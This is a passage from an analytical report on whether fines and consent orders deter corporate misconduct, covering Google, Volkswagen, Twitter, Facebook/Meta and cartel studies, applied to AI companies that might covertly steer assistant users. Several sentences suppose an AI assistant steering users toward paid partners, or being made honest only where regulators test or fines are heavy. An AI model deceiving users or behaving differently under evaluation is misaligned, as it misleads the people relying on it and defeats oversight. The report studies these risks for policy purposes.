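Google's fine was €2.42 billion. There is no figure for its gain, so it is only possible to calculate how large a gain the fine could have deterred. At a 20 per cent chance of sanction, the fine would have been enough if Google expected to gain less than €485 million, or about €51 million a year over the nine and a half years. At a one-in-three chance, the limit rises to about €85 million a year.

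Google has since had to compensate some of its rivals. In July 2026 a Stockholm court found that it had harmed the comparison site PriceRunner by favouring its own service "for many years" (Digital Journal, *Swedish court orders Google pay nearly $2 bn*, 2026) and ordered it to pay €1.7 billion (Euronews, *Google ordered to pay Klarna €1.7 billion over search abuse*, 2026). Google is also paying the comparison site Heureka about €17 million (Dobler, *Google zahlt Preisvergleich Heureka Schadensersatz*, 2026). If the Swedish award stands, the total comes to about €4.1 billion, and a 20 per cent chance of having to pay it could have deterred a gain of up to about €87 million a year.

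An AI assistant that always recommends its maker's own products would be doing something similar to what Google did. But the EU rule that Google broke applies only to dominant companies, and Google had more than 90 per cent of the search market in most of the countries concerned. An AI company with strong competitors could favour itself in the same way without breaking that rule.

### Volkswagen

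In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to become stricter. Supervisors realised they couldn't build an engine that would both meet the new limits and sell well, so their engineers wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test. The engine ran cleanly during the test, but on the road the software weakened the emissions controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. When some engineers objected in autumn 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

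Volkswagen marketed the cars to Americans as "clean diesel" and put a label on every engine stating that it met the emissions rules. It sold about 585,000 of them from 2009 to 2015.

A small study exposed Volkswagen's software. The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. On the road, two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, about five years after the first cars with the software were sold.

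Regulators needed another year and a half to get an explanation. Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that they knew would not fix the cause. In August 2015 an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told a Californian regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. By then Volkswagen had also programmed the software to check whether the steering wheel was turning, because the wheel stays still in laboratory tests.

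In April 2014, staff briefed a supervisor on the substantial fines per vehicle that the company could face. The cars were already on the road by then, and the prospect of these fines gave managers a reason to keep hiding the software.

German prosecutors produced the only official estimate of what Volkswagen gained. Fortune (2016) reported that they set out to measure how much the company had saved by using software instead of more expensive exhaust technology. Volkswagen's *Administrative order imposing a fine* reports that in 2018 they ordered it to pay €1 billion, made up of €995 million in disgorgement and the maximum penalty of €5 million. The disgorgement works out at €93 for each of Volkswagen's 10.7 million affected cars. That is probably too low for the American cars, because Volkswagen couldn't legally have sold them without the software. Volkswagen (2018) also announced a parallel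 order for its subsidiary Audi to pay €800 million, including a €5 million penalty.

American prosecutors put the loss to Volkswagen owners at $8.5 billion after halving their estimate. The full estimate was therefore about $17.1 billion, or $29,000 per car. That is roughly the price of a new car, so it overstates what owners lost by treating their cars as worthless.

They halved the loss because either side might have lost at a contested hearing. In the economic theory, uncertainty about punishment is a reason to raise the penalty, but halving the loss does the opposite. The sentencing guidelines then required multiplying the halved figure by at least two, which brought it back to $17.1 billion. That equalled the harm, with nothing added for the chance that Volkswagen might never have been caught. After a discount of about 20 per cent for cooperation and a credit of $11 billion for settlements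 with owners and a pollution fund, the criminal fine was $2.8 billion. Volkswagen paid another $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

By June 2018, Volkswagen's fines and repair costs in the United States had reached about $24 billion (about €20 billion at the time), according to Autocar's *Dieselgate*.

### Penalties compared with gains

The last column of the table shows how likely a sanction would have to be before the violation lost money on average. It ignores delay, which would raise every figure.

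| Case | Gain | Users' loss | Paid | Paid ÷ gain | Chance of sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivago, counting extra revenue | A$53–58 million | A$30 million | A$44.7 million | 0.8 | Over 100% |
| Trivago, counting profit | A$1.7–3.0 million | A$30 million | A$44.7 million | 15–26 | 4–7% |
| Practice Fusion, pain alert only | $0.96 million | Unknown | $26.4 million | 27 | 3.6% |
| Google Shopping, fine only | Unknown | Unknown | €2.42 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
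| Volkswagen and Audi, German orders only | €1.79 billion | Unknown | €1.80 billion | 1.0 | 99% |
| Volkswagen and Audi, with US costs | €1.79 billion | $17.1 billion (US buyers) | About €22 billion | 12 | 8% |

Whether Trivago's A$44.7 million penalty was large enough to deter depends heavily on how its gain is measured. The penalty is too small to deter anyone if the gain is the extra revenue, but if the gain is profit, it is large enough even when the chance of being penalised is one in fifteen. An AI company could make the same argument for using profit, because it also spends most of its revenue and could claim that steering users earned it a tiny profit or a loss. The ACCC could at least establish Trivago's extra revenue by comparing each highlighted offer with the cheapest one on file. An AI assistant may keep no record of the options it rejected, which could make that comparison difficult.

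Volkswagen's total bill was large enough to make cheating unprofitable even with only an 8 per cent chance of being caught, but its managers would have had to foresee that bill in 2006 for it to deter them. If they expected penalties on the German scale, cheating was profitable unless they were almost certain to be caught. Most of the difference between those penalties and the total bill came from the United States, and much of it was the cost of compensating owners and fixing cars. An AI company that had steered its users could usually stop by changing a prompt or retraining a model, so it would have no comparable repair bill.

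Three of the products could be checked from outside the company. Anyone could compare the price Trivago highlighted in green with the others on the page, rivals could look up their own ranking on Google, and researchers could measure a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. Practice Fusion's alert was harder to judge from outside because it resembled honest medical guidance, and prosecutors built their case on internal documents. A steered recommendation from an AI assistant is also hard to judge from outside, because it resembles honest advice.

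### The companies missing from the table

Like the cartel records, the table includes only companies that authorities caught, so it does not show how many others did the same and escaped. If ten companies did so in total, the chance of sanction was 40 per cent, and Volkswagen's total bill was several times the amount needed to deter. If a hundred did, the chance was 4 per cent, Volkswagen's bill was about half the amount needed, and Practice Fusion's criminal penalty was only just enough.

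The companies that escaped punishment were probably also subtler. Trivago passed over a cheaper offer in two thirds of its listings, and Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. A hotel site that passed over cheaper offers in one listing out of twenty could have blamed out-of-date prices, and it may have kept everything it earned by doing so.

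## What do consent orders at large technology companies show?

An American company that deceives its users for the first time usually pays no federal fine. Under Section 5, the FTC can make the company stop, but it generally can't seek a civil penalty until the company breaks an order that already binds it. The agency therefore tends to settle a first case with a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. Twitter, Google and Facebook each accepted one in 2011 or 2012, and each later paid a penalty for breaching it.

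### Why a first deception rarely brings a fine

Until 2021, the FTC could ask a federal court directly for refunds and disgorgement. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it seek an injunction, and for decades courts had read this as allowing those remedies too. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still seek money under Section 19, but the process is slower. In an ordinary deception case, it must first win an administrative order, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Even then, the court can only redress consumers' injuries, so the company may keep any profit beyond that.

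Injuries are hard to prove when the product is free. Jules Polonetsky, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says that in privacy cases the FTC has trouble getting refunds for people who never paid anything (Polonetsky, in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*). Users of a free AI assistant who book a slightly worse hotel lose money, but they pay it to the hotel, and few could show what they would have booked otherwise.

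Disgorgement alone was a weak deterrent in the earlier worked example, and the FTC may now be unable to obtain even that for a first violation. A company that keeps steering after signing an order pays a federal civil penalty only if the agency catches it twice. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent each time, the company is caught twice in 4 per cent of cases.

Some statutes, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, do carry penalties for a first violation. The FTC can also seek penalties from companies that knowingly break one of its formal rules. One such rule, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses from presenting an outlet they control as a source of independent reviews when the products it covers include their own. The rule might cover an assistant that quietly recommends its maker's products, though not one that favours a paying partner.

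The FTC can also formally warn a company that the agency has already found a practice deceptive in another case, and seek penalties if the company engages in it anyway. But the earlier finding can't come from a settlement, because the statute refers to a final order "other than a consent order", as quoted in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. If the agency settled with one AI company over hidden steering, it couldn't use that settlement to fine the next one. State authorities can still often fine a first violation under their own consumer laws.

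### Twitter and Google

Twitter's order followed two break-ins in 2009, when hackers gained administrative control of the service. The FTC alleged that Twitter had misled users about how well it protected their information. The order, final in March 2011, barred it from misleading them again about privacy or security.

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and also let advertisers use those details to target ads. More than 140 million users supplied them. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019. In 2020 it told investors that it expected to pay between $150 million and $250 million, and in May 2022 it settled for $150 million.

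Twitter's gain from the breach is unknown, but a small increase in revenue would have covered the $150 million penalty. The company's revenue was roughly $14.6 billion over the period of the breach. If better targeting raised that by 1 per cent, and the extra advertising cost almost nothing to sell, Twitter would have roughly broken even after paying the penalty. If the chance of sanction was 20 per cent, an increase of 0.2 per cent would have covered the expected penalty. The delay also helped Twitter, because $150 million discounted at 8 per cent a year to the middle of the breach is worth about $95 million.

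Google's order came in October 2011, after the FTC accused it of misleading Gmail users when it launched a social network called Buzz. By then Google was already telling users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep its advertising cookies from tracking them, while using a technical trick to get around those settings. A Stanford researcher exposed this first breach of the order in February 2012, and that August Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting liability.

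The penalty was about 0.06 per cent of Google's annual revenue, or five hours' worth. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) cites a court filing in which the FTC estimated that Google had gained no more than $4 million. The penalty was therefore at least 5.6 times the gain, enough to make the tracking unprofitable if Google expected at least an 18 per cent chance of paying. Relative to the gain, it may have been a stronger deterrent than Twitter's penalty, even though Twitter's was a larger share of revenue, at 3 per cent.

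| Company | Order | Breach | Penalty | Share of previous year's revenue | First breach to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2011 | 2013–2019 | $150 million | 3% | 9 years |
| Google | 2011 | 2011–2012 | $22.5 million | 0.06% | About 1 year |
| Facebook | 2012 | 2012–2018 | $5 billion | 9% | Over 7 years |

For Facebook, the table uses revenue for 2018, the year before it agreed to pay.

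The timing probably reflects how visible each breach was. A researcher could watch Safari accept a cookie it should have refused. Hidden steering is closer to the Twitter case, in which nobody outside the company could see why an advertisement had reached a particular user.

### Facebook's first order and how it broke it

The FTC's first complaint against Facebook had eight counts. One alleged that when users limited posts to friends, Facebook also shared them with the makers of any app those friends used. The company settled in 2011 "for no money", as Chopra later put it in The Regulatory Review's *Lessons from the FTC’s Facebook Saga*. The order became final in 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected users' privacy and required it to run a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years.

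Within months, according to Chopra, Facebook changed its settings in a way that hid how to opt out of sharing with outside developers. In 2014 it announced that apps could no longer collect data about their users' friends. But it gave existing apps another year, and some developers kept their access until at least June 2018, according to the FTC.

One of the alleged breaches closely resembles hidden steering. Users relied on a policy that looked neutral, but when an app took more data than the policy allowed, Facebook's response depended on how much the app's developer spent on advertising. Internal documents mentioned a spending threshold above which apps could keep collecting the data and below which they lost access.

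The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after journalists reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, again without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

### Was $5 billion enough?

Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion and its profit $22.1 billion, according to the broadcaster KQED, so the penalty was about 9 per cent of that year's revenue and 23 per cent of its profit. Facebook could easily afford it, with $45.24 billion in cash when it warned investors of the fine (Fortune's *Facebook Says it May Be Fined Up to $5 Billion* (2019)). Comparing the penalty with a single year's revenue makes it look larger than it was, because the breach lasted more than five years. The penalty was 3 per cent of the roughly $162 billion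 Facebook took in from 2013 to 2018.

The three Republican commissioners approved the settlement and the two Democrats opposed it. The majority argued that a court would probably not have awarded more, since judges compare a penalty with those in earlier cases. The $5 billion was 222 times what Google had paid in 2012. According to the news site ThinkProgress, the chairman, Joe Simons, said that given the agency's limited authority, its "only real choice" was to settle. ThinkProgress also said that a court case against a rich opponent would probably be slow.

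Chopra thought the majority should have compared the penalty with Facebook's gain. To match the Google penalty by that measure, the $5 billion would have to be 5.6 times the gain, so Facebook could have gained no more than about $890 million, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue over the six years. Chopra believed the gain was well above $5 billion, because many more users would have opted out of sharing if they had known how, and the platform would then have been worth less to developers. If so, Facebook would have made money even if it had been certain to pay the penalty. But neither he nor the majority published an estimate. With a 20 per cent chance of sanction, $5 billion deters a gain of up to $1 billion. The available evidence does not show whether Facebook gained more than that, though a company so dependent on personal data could easily have done so.

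Whether a court would have awarded more is also uncertain. The maximum was $42,530 per violation. If each deceived user counted as one violation, about 118,000 users would have been enough to reach $5 billion, and Facebook had deceived tens of millions. But courts rarely award penalties near such a maximum. Chopra lists five factors that they weigh: the unjust gain, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, its good or bad faith, and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. As in the Trivago case, the chance of escaping detection isn't among them.

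The judge who approved the settlement, Timothy Kelly, called the alleged conduct "unscrupulous" and wrote that he "might well have fashioned different remedies" if the choice had been his, according to EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020). He approved it because the law required him to defer to the government. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge went much further under different law, ordering the company, by then called Meta, to pay $25 billion over its public statements about privacy (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

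The second dispute was about the people in charge. Under the new order, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019), the Republican commissioner called this requirement one of several "speed bumps" for a company that had lacked a culture of compliance. She also said the FTC had no legal authority to remove Zuckerberg.

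The certificates apply only to future conduct. The settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from liability for past conduct, although the majority cited no sworn testimony from any of them. Chopra claims that an FTC official more or less admitted at the press conference that the commissioners had given up seeking Zuckerberg's testimony and documents in exchange for a higher fine. If that is right, the trade weakened deterrence where, in theory, it is most needed, because shareholders paid the extra money while the managers who might have approved the breaches were protected. Zuckerberg bore part of the cost through his own shares, but most managers own far less of the company. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg, according to Next TV's *FTC Levies $5 Billion Facebook Fine*.

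The settlement also released the company from claims over any other breach of the 2012 order, including those the FTC did not know about. A company that hides its violations well gains the most from such a release, since one payment covers whatever investigators missed. As a simple safeguard, Chopra suggested making Facebook attest that it knew of no further violations.

The commissioners also disagreed about what an order can require. The new order required a privacy review of every new or changed product, a written record of the risks, and a committee of independent directors. Chopra compared this to letting carmakers write down the pros and cons of seat belts and then decide whether to install them. Wilson argued that remedies must relate to the violations in the complaint, and that what data the whole industry may collect should be decided by Congress rather than through a case against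 one company. Her objection would be weaker in a case of hidden steering, because an order that forbade a company to let payments influence its rankings would ban the violation itself without setting policy for other companies.

Wilson and Chopra agreed more about the lack of fines for first violations than about the settlement. Wilson asked Congress to let the FTC fine companies for initial privacy violations, and Chopra has since criticised the agency's habit of "no-money, no-fault" settlements.

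### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to rewrite its 2020 order against Meta. It alleged that the company's privacy programme had serious gaps, that some apps had kept receiving data after users stopped using them, and that coding errors in Messenger Kids had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. The new terms would have banned Meta from making money from data about users under 18, and from launching any new product until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps.

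The commissioners voted 3–0 for the proposal, but one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was sufficiently related to the earlier violations (Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*). Meta disputed the findings and called the plan a "political stunt". It also said that by the end of 2023 it would have spent $5 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, according to The Record. If that figure is right, complying with the order has cost about as much as the fine, though Meta would presumably have spent some of that money anyway. A company deciding whether to risk a violation should count both the fine and the cost of complying with an order.

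Meta then challenged the FTC's power to change the order at all. The dispute is over whether the detailed privacy terms of the 2020 settlement belong to the FTC or to the court. The two sides had put those terms in an attachment to a short court order that dealt with the $5 billion, and the FTC also issued the attachment as an order of its own. The FTC can reopen its own terms when the public interest requires, but Meta argues that only the court can change terms that belong to the court.

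Judge Kelly sided with the FTC in November 2023. Meta brought a separate constitutional challenge, and in March 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to halt the agency's proceedings while that case continued. In January 2025 the FTC rejected several of Meta's arguments against its authority. But that May the appeals court reversed Kelly's ruling. Writing for the court in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Randolph (2025) concluded that the attachment was part of the district court's order, largely because Kelly had described it that way when he approved the settlement. The appeals court sent the case back to Kelly to decide whether the FTC could still proceed.

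Meta renewed its request for an injunction, arguing that the FTC was making it "relitigate a matter finally decided" (MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). In November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC made its proposal, the two sides were still arguing about who had the power to consider it. Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the court alone controls the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

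Even if the FTC won, it would not obtain a fine. The agency has said that this proceeding covers only future conduct, and that the government would have to go to court to seek penalties for past conduct. A company under an order can therefore spend years contesting a change to it while continuing the business that the change would restrict. An AI company could do the same, and might replace the model in question several times in those years.

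### What the assessors checked

Under the 2012 order, Facebook paid for its own assessments and, with the FTC's approval, chose PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms, to do them. Every two years PwC had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of Facebook's size, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information.

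In its report for the two years to February 2017, PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective. Some developers still had access to the data of users' friends in that period, and Facebook learned of Cambridge Analytica's data harvesting from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC had also found Google's controls effective for the six months to April 2012, although Google's tracking of Safari users came to light during those months.

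This is probably because such an assessment tests whether a company's controls operate as described. If the control is that a lawyer reviews every new feature, the assessor can confirm that the reviews took place without checking whether what the company tells users is true. An assessor could likewise pass an AI company after confirming that a committee had approved each change to the ranking system, without ever comparing the rankings with the commissions. Chopra also notes that an assessor that wants to be rehired has a reason not to upset its client.

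Twitter's order also required assessments, but Twitter itself disclosed the misuse of phone numbers. In 2022 its former head of security, Peiter Zatko, alleged that the company had never complied with the 2011 order.

Under the 2020 order, Facebook still pays its assessor, but the FTC must approve the assessor, Facebook can't remove it on its own, and the assessor may not simply take management's word. The first report under these rules, which covered only the six months to April 2021, identified "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, as quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The contrast with PwC's reports suggests that an assessor's powers affect what it finds, but this is weak evidence because the new programme was much larger and had only just started, so there was more to find fault with. Chopra had predicted that an assessor without a benchmark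 for effectiveness would achieve little. This assessor did find problems, and the FTC used them to justify its 2023 proposal, but Meta has so far paid no federal penalty for them.

### What three cases can prove

In all three cases, the company breached its order despite large potential penalties and regular assessments. An order is therefore not always enough by itself, but these cases don't show how often orders fail, because they are well known for the breaches. Microsoft accepted a 20-year order over its Passport sign-in service in 2002, and the FTC never announced a penalty for breaching it, so either Microsoft complied or nobody caught a breach.

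A company under an order also attracts more scrutiny than its rivals. It has to keep records and hand them over, and any false statement about privacy becomes a possible breach of the order. Twitter and Facebook both took phone numbers for security and used them for advertising. A company with no order could have done the same without appearing in any count of repeat offenders. Orders may also have prevented violations, but nobody can observe how many.

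The count also depends on what qualifies as a repeat. Google hasn't paid another penalty for breaching the 2011 order, but in 2019 it paid $170 million to the FTC and New York under the children's privacy law, over children's data on YouTube. That payment would count in judging whether Google became more careful with personal data, but might not in judging whether the order worked.

Systematic counts of repeat offenders exist for other kinds of corporate misconduct. In Ormosi's cartel data, the European Commission caught 19 per cent of the companies more than once. The US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said in 2021 that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. Her figure is not directly comparable with Ormosi's because it is a share of settlements rather than companies, and it could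 be high simply because a few very large companies settle repeatedly.

Neither figure shows whether a sanction made a company behave better, since that requires a comparison with a similar company that wasn't sanctioned. The FTC issues orders against companies it already suspects, and these would probably break the law more often than others even if the orders did some good.

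## Do fines change what companies do?

The break-even rule assumes that companies compare what they gain from a violation with what they expect to pay. Outsiders can rarely see whether managers do this. Meta is an exception, because its staff wrote down such a comparison for fraudulent advertising. Studies of many companies have found mixed evidence on whether sanctions reduce violations.

### What Meta expected to pay for scam ads

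In late 2025 the news agency Reuters reported on internal Meta documents. Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those that falsely claimed to come from a well-known brand. Meta was certain it would be fined over scam ads and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Staff concluded that the revenue from these higher-risk ads would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators.

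In terms of the break-even rule, Meta put the chance of sanction at close to 100 per cent, but expected a penalty worth only about seven weeks of the revenue. A larger penalty could have changed that calculation, but better detection could hardly have done so. The revenue overstates the gain, because Meta auctions its ad space, and if it removes a scam ad, the next bidder takes the space for a little less. But if the $1 billion penalty covered a single year, keeping the ads was profitable as long as removing them would have cost Meta more than about 15 per cent of their revenue.

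In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking steps that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue, or about $135 million. That limit was less than 4 per cent of what the legally riskier scam ads earned in six months, and it included revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. In October 2024, executives had presented Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on countries where Meta feared that regulators would act soon. They then aimed to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027.

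Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. He called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but did not provide a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 per cent was a revenue projection, not a hard limit. He also said that Meta does not wait for regulators to force it to act, and that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Meta may well have reduced scams substantially but stopped when going further would have cost more than the fines.

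These ads came from outside advertisers, so the documents concern Meta's failure to remove ads rather than its own recommendations. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and a lower threshold would have blocked more honest businesses. A company that tells its own assistant to favour a partner has no such excuse, since it can delete the instruction. The documents are therefore evidence of how one large technology company weighs fines, but little evidence of how assistants behave.

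Meta's forecast of $1 billion may turn out to be too low. In October 2026 Rhode Island sued the company over scam ads, drawing on the Reuters stories (Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state wants refunds for consumers, the profits from the ads, and a civil penalty for each violation. Penalties counted per violation can be enormous. The $25 billion award in the New Mexico privacy case covered 43 million violations, and the judge had reduced it from $220 billion (Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Meta plans to appeal (Compton (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*). That case concerned different conduct. The award also came two years after Meta's staff made their estimate, so it can't have deterred anyone in 2024, but it may influence what companies expect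 from now on.

### A fine larger than the profit

Meta behaved differently in Taiwan, where the threatened penalty was much larger. In 2023 Taiwan passed a law that required social media platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, but regulators were not satisfied with what it did in that time. In 2024 they required platforms to verify all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, so leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers there before the deadline. It chose not to in most other countries because it estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost $2 billion and up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue.

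About $342 million of Meta's annual advertising revenue in Taiwan had come from ads that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Fines on 1,900 ads would have cancelled out that revenue. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations, yet the Taiwanese government says that investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent. The threat of fines was not the only cause, since the government also scanned ads with its own software and set up a website for reporting them. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent.

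The clearest example of a large technology company complying under threat of a fine comes from Taiwan, but violations there were easy for regulators to detect because the ads are public and an advertiser is either verified or not. An authority investigating hidden steering would have no test that simple, so the same $180,000 fine would be a weaker threat.

Meta's system also showed the scam ads it had blocked in Taiwan more often to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. An AI company could similarly give its assistant an honest system prompt in countries with heavy fines and a biased one everywhere else.

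A company under pressure from regulators can also improve what the regulators see more than what users experience. In Japan, officials were searching Meta's public database of ads to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which searches the officials were likely to make, ran them repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone replied for Meta that the deleted ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram, so users benefited too. Users of an AI assistant might benefit much less if the company made its answers honest only on the questions an authority usually tests.

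A high maximum fine may also lose its effect if authorities rarely use it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover since May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, whose technology the sites used. For visitors from the EU, the number fell by 15 per cent in the week after the law took effect but returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. The websites may have noticed that few fines followed, and they may also have found legal ways to use the same technology, such as asking visitors for consent.

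### How much cartel law deters

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the violations that companies decide against. *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* (Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi) addresses this problem by studying cartels that were legal, either because the country had no law against them or because it had exempted the industry. These cartels show what companies do when they have no punishment to fear.

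In *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, Bos, Davies and colleagues (2018) compared the overcharges of legal and illegal cartels, meaning how far each cartel raised its price above the competitive level. They used 390 observations of legal cartels and 1,107 of illegal ones that were discovered.

| Overcharge | Share of legal cartels | Share of harm from legal cartels | Share of discovered illegal cartels |
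|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6.4% | 24% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 6.4% to 40% | 42% | 14% | 64% |
| Above 40% | 35% | 85% | 23% |

When cartels were legal, there were 84 high-overcharge cartels for every 100 medium ones. Among the illegal cartels that were discovered, there were only 36. If authorities are at least as likely to discover a high-overcharge cartel as a medium one, undetected cartels can't explain the drop. The law must have prevented at least 57 per cent of high-overcharge cartels, even if it prevented no medium ones. High-overcharge cartels cause 85 per cent of the harm, so preventing 57 per cent of them removes about 48 per cent of all the harm that cartels could do.

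Davies and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty, varying the chance of detection from 10 to 33 per cent and the share of cartels deterred from 10 to 90 per cent. In the median result, the law deterred 69 per cent of potential harm, 24 per cent went undetected, and authorities discovered 7 per cent. In nine simulations out of ten, the share of harm deterred was between 53 and 84 per cent.

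The estimate of about two thirds is uncertain because it depends partly on the range of deterrence rates that the researchers assumed, and partly on their assumption that the most harmful cartels are not better at hiding. When they dropped the second assumption, the low end of the estimated range fell from 53 to 24 per cent. Bos and colleagues compared legal cartels that mostly existed before 1945 with illegal ones that mostly existed afterwards. They adjusted for the differences they could observe, but they describe their result as only the first tentative confirmation that cartel law deters.

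Cartels also risk more than fines. Customers can sue, managers can go to prison in some countries, and any member can escape punishment by confessing first. An AI company that steers users on its own has no accomplice who could confess. No authority has yet punished such a company for hidden steering, so there is no reason to expect the law already deters two thirds of it.

The pattern of missing cartels may be more useful for AI than the percentage. In Bos and colleagues' theory, companies don't form cartels that would earn less than the expected penalty, and the cartels that would charge the most lower their prices to avoid attention and to keep members from cheating. Enforcement therefore leaves fewer cartels with very small or very large overcharges, and most of those that remain fall in between. An AI company that took the risk of punishment seriously might likewise stop steering users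 where it earned little, and steer them more gently where it earned a lot.

### Studies of many kinds of corporate crime

Cartels are only one type of offence. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of studies on pollution, workplace safety, financial misconduct and other violations. The table shows its averages for studies that compared companies at a single point in time and reported a correlation between enforcement and crime. A correlation of 0 means no link, 1 means a perfect link, and positive numbers mean that more enforcement went with less crime.

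| Measure | Results combined | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combination of measures had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Its correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences between companies. The interval for punitive sanctions also includes 0.11, so fines alone may be as effective as the combination. The results for inspections are even harder to interpret. Eight other studies, which compared groups of companies, found that regulatory policy had a large deterrent effect.

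These averages may also understate deterrence because authorities tend to punish the companies that break the law most, as with the FTC's orders. Studies that follow companies over time should be less affected by this, but Simpson and colleagues found only two results from such studies for punitive sanctions on companies, and their average did not differ significantly from zero.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) later analysed 58 studies in *What Works?* and again found the most consistent effect where authorities used several measures. They recommend regular inspections together with advice to the industry. 3ie, which rates such reviews, has low confidence in this one and high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues. Some of the same researchers later used their own data to show that averaging results across studies is problematic when the studies define corporate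 crime so differently that both a missing safety sign and a billion-dollar fraud count (Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*). For hidden steering, these reviews offer at most a reason not to rely on fines alone.

### What a scandal costs in reputation

Customers and investors may leave a company they no longer trust, and that prospect could deter the company even when the fine is too small. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) looked for such losses in share prices. They compared the fall in a company's market value when news of a violation broke with its fines, damages and clean-up costs. Any loss beyond those costs could be due to a damaged reputation.

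A study of 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000 found that companies lost almost no market value beyond their legal costs. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 per cent at the first report of allegations, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. A company worth $1 billion would have lost about $17 million, and legal costs were of a similar size. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and got the same result with both the original cases and newer ones.

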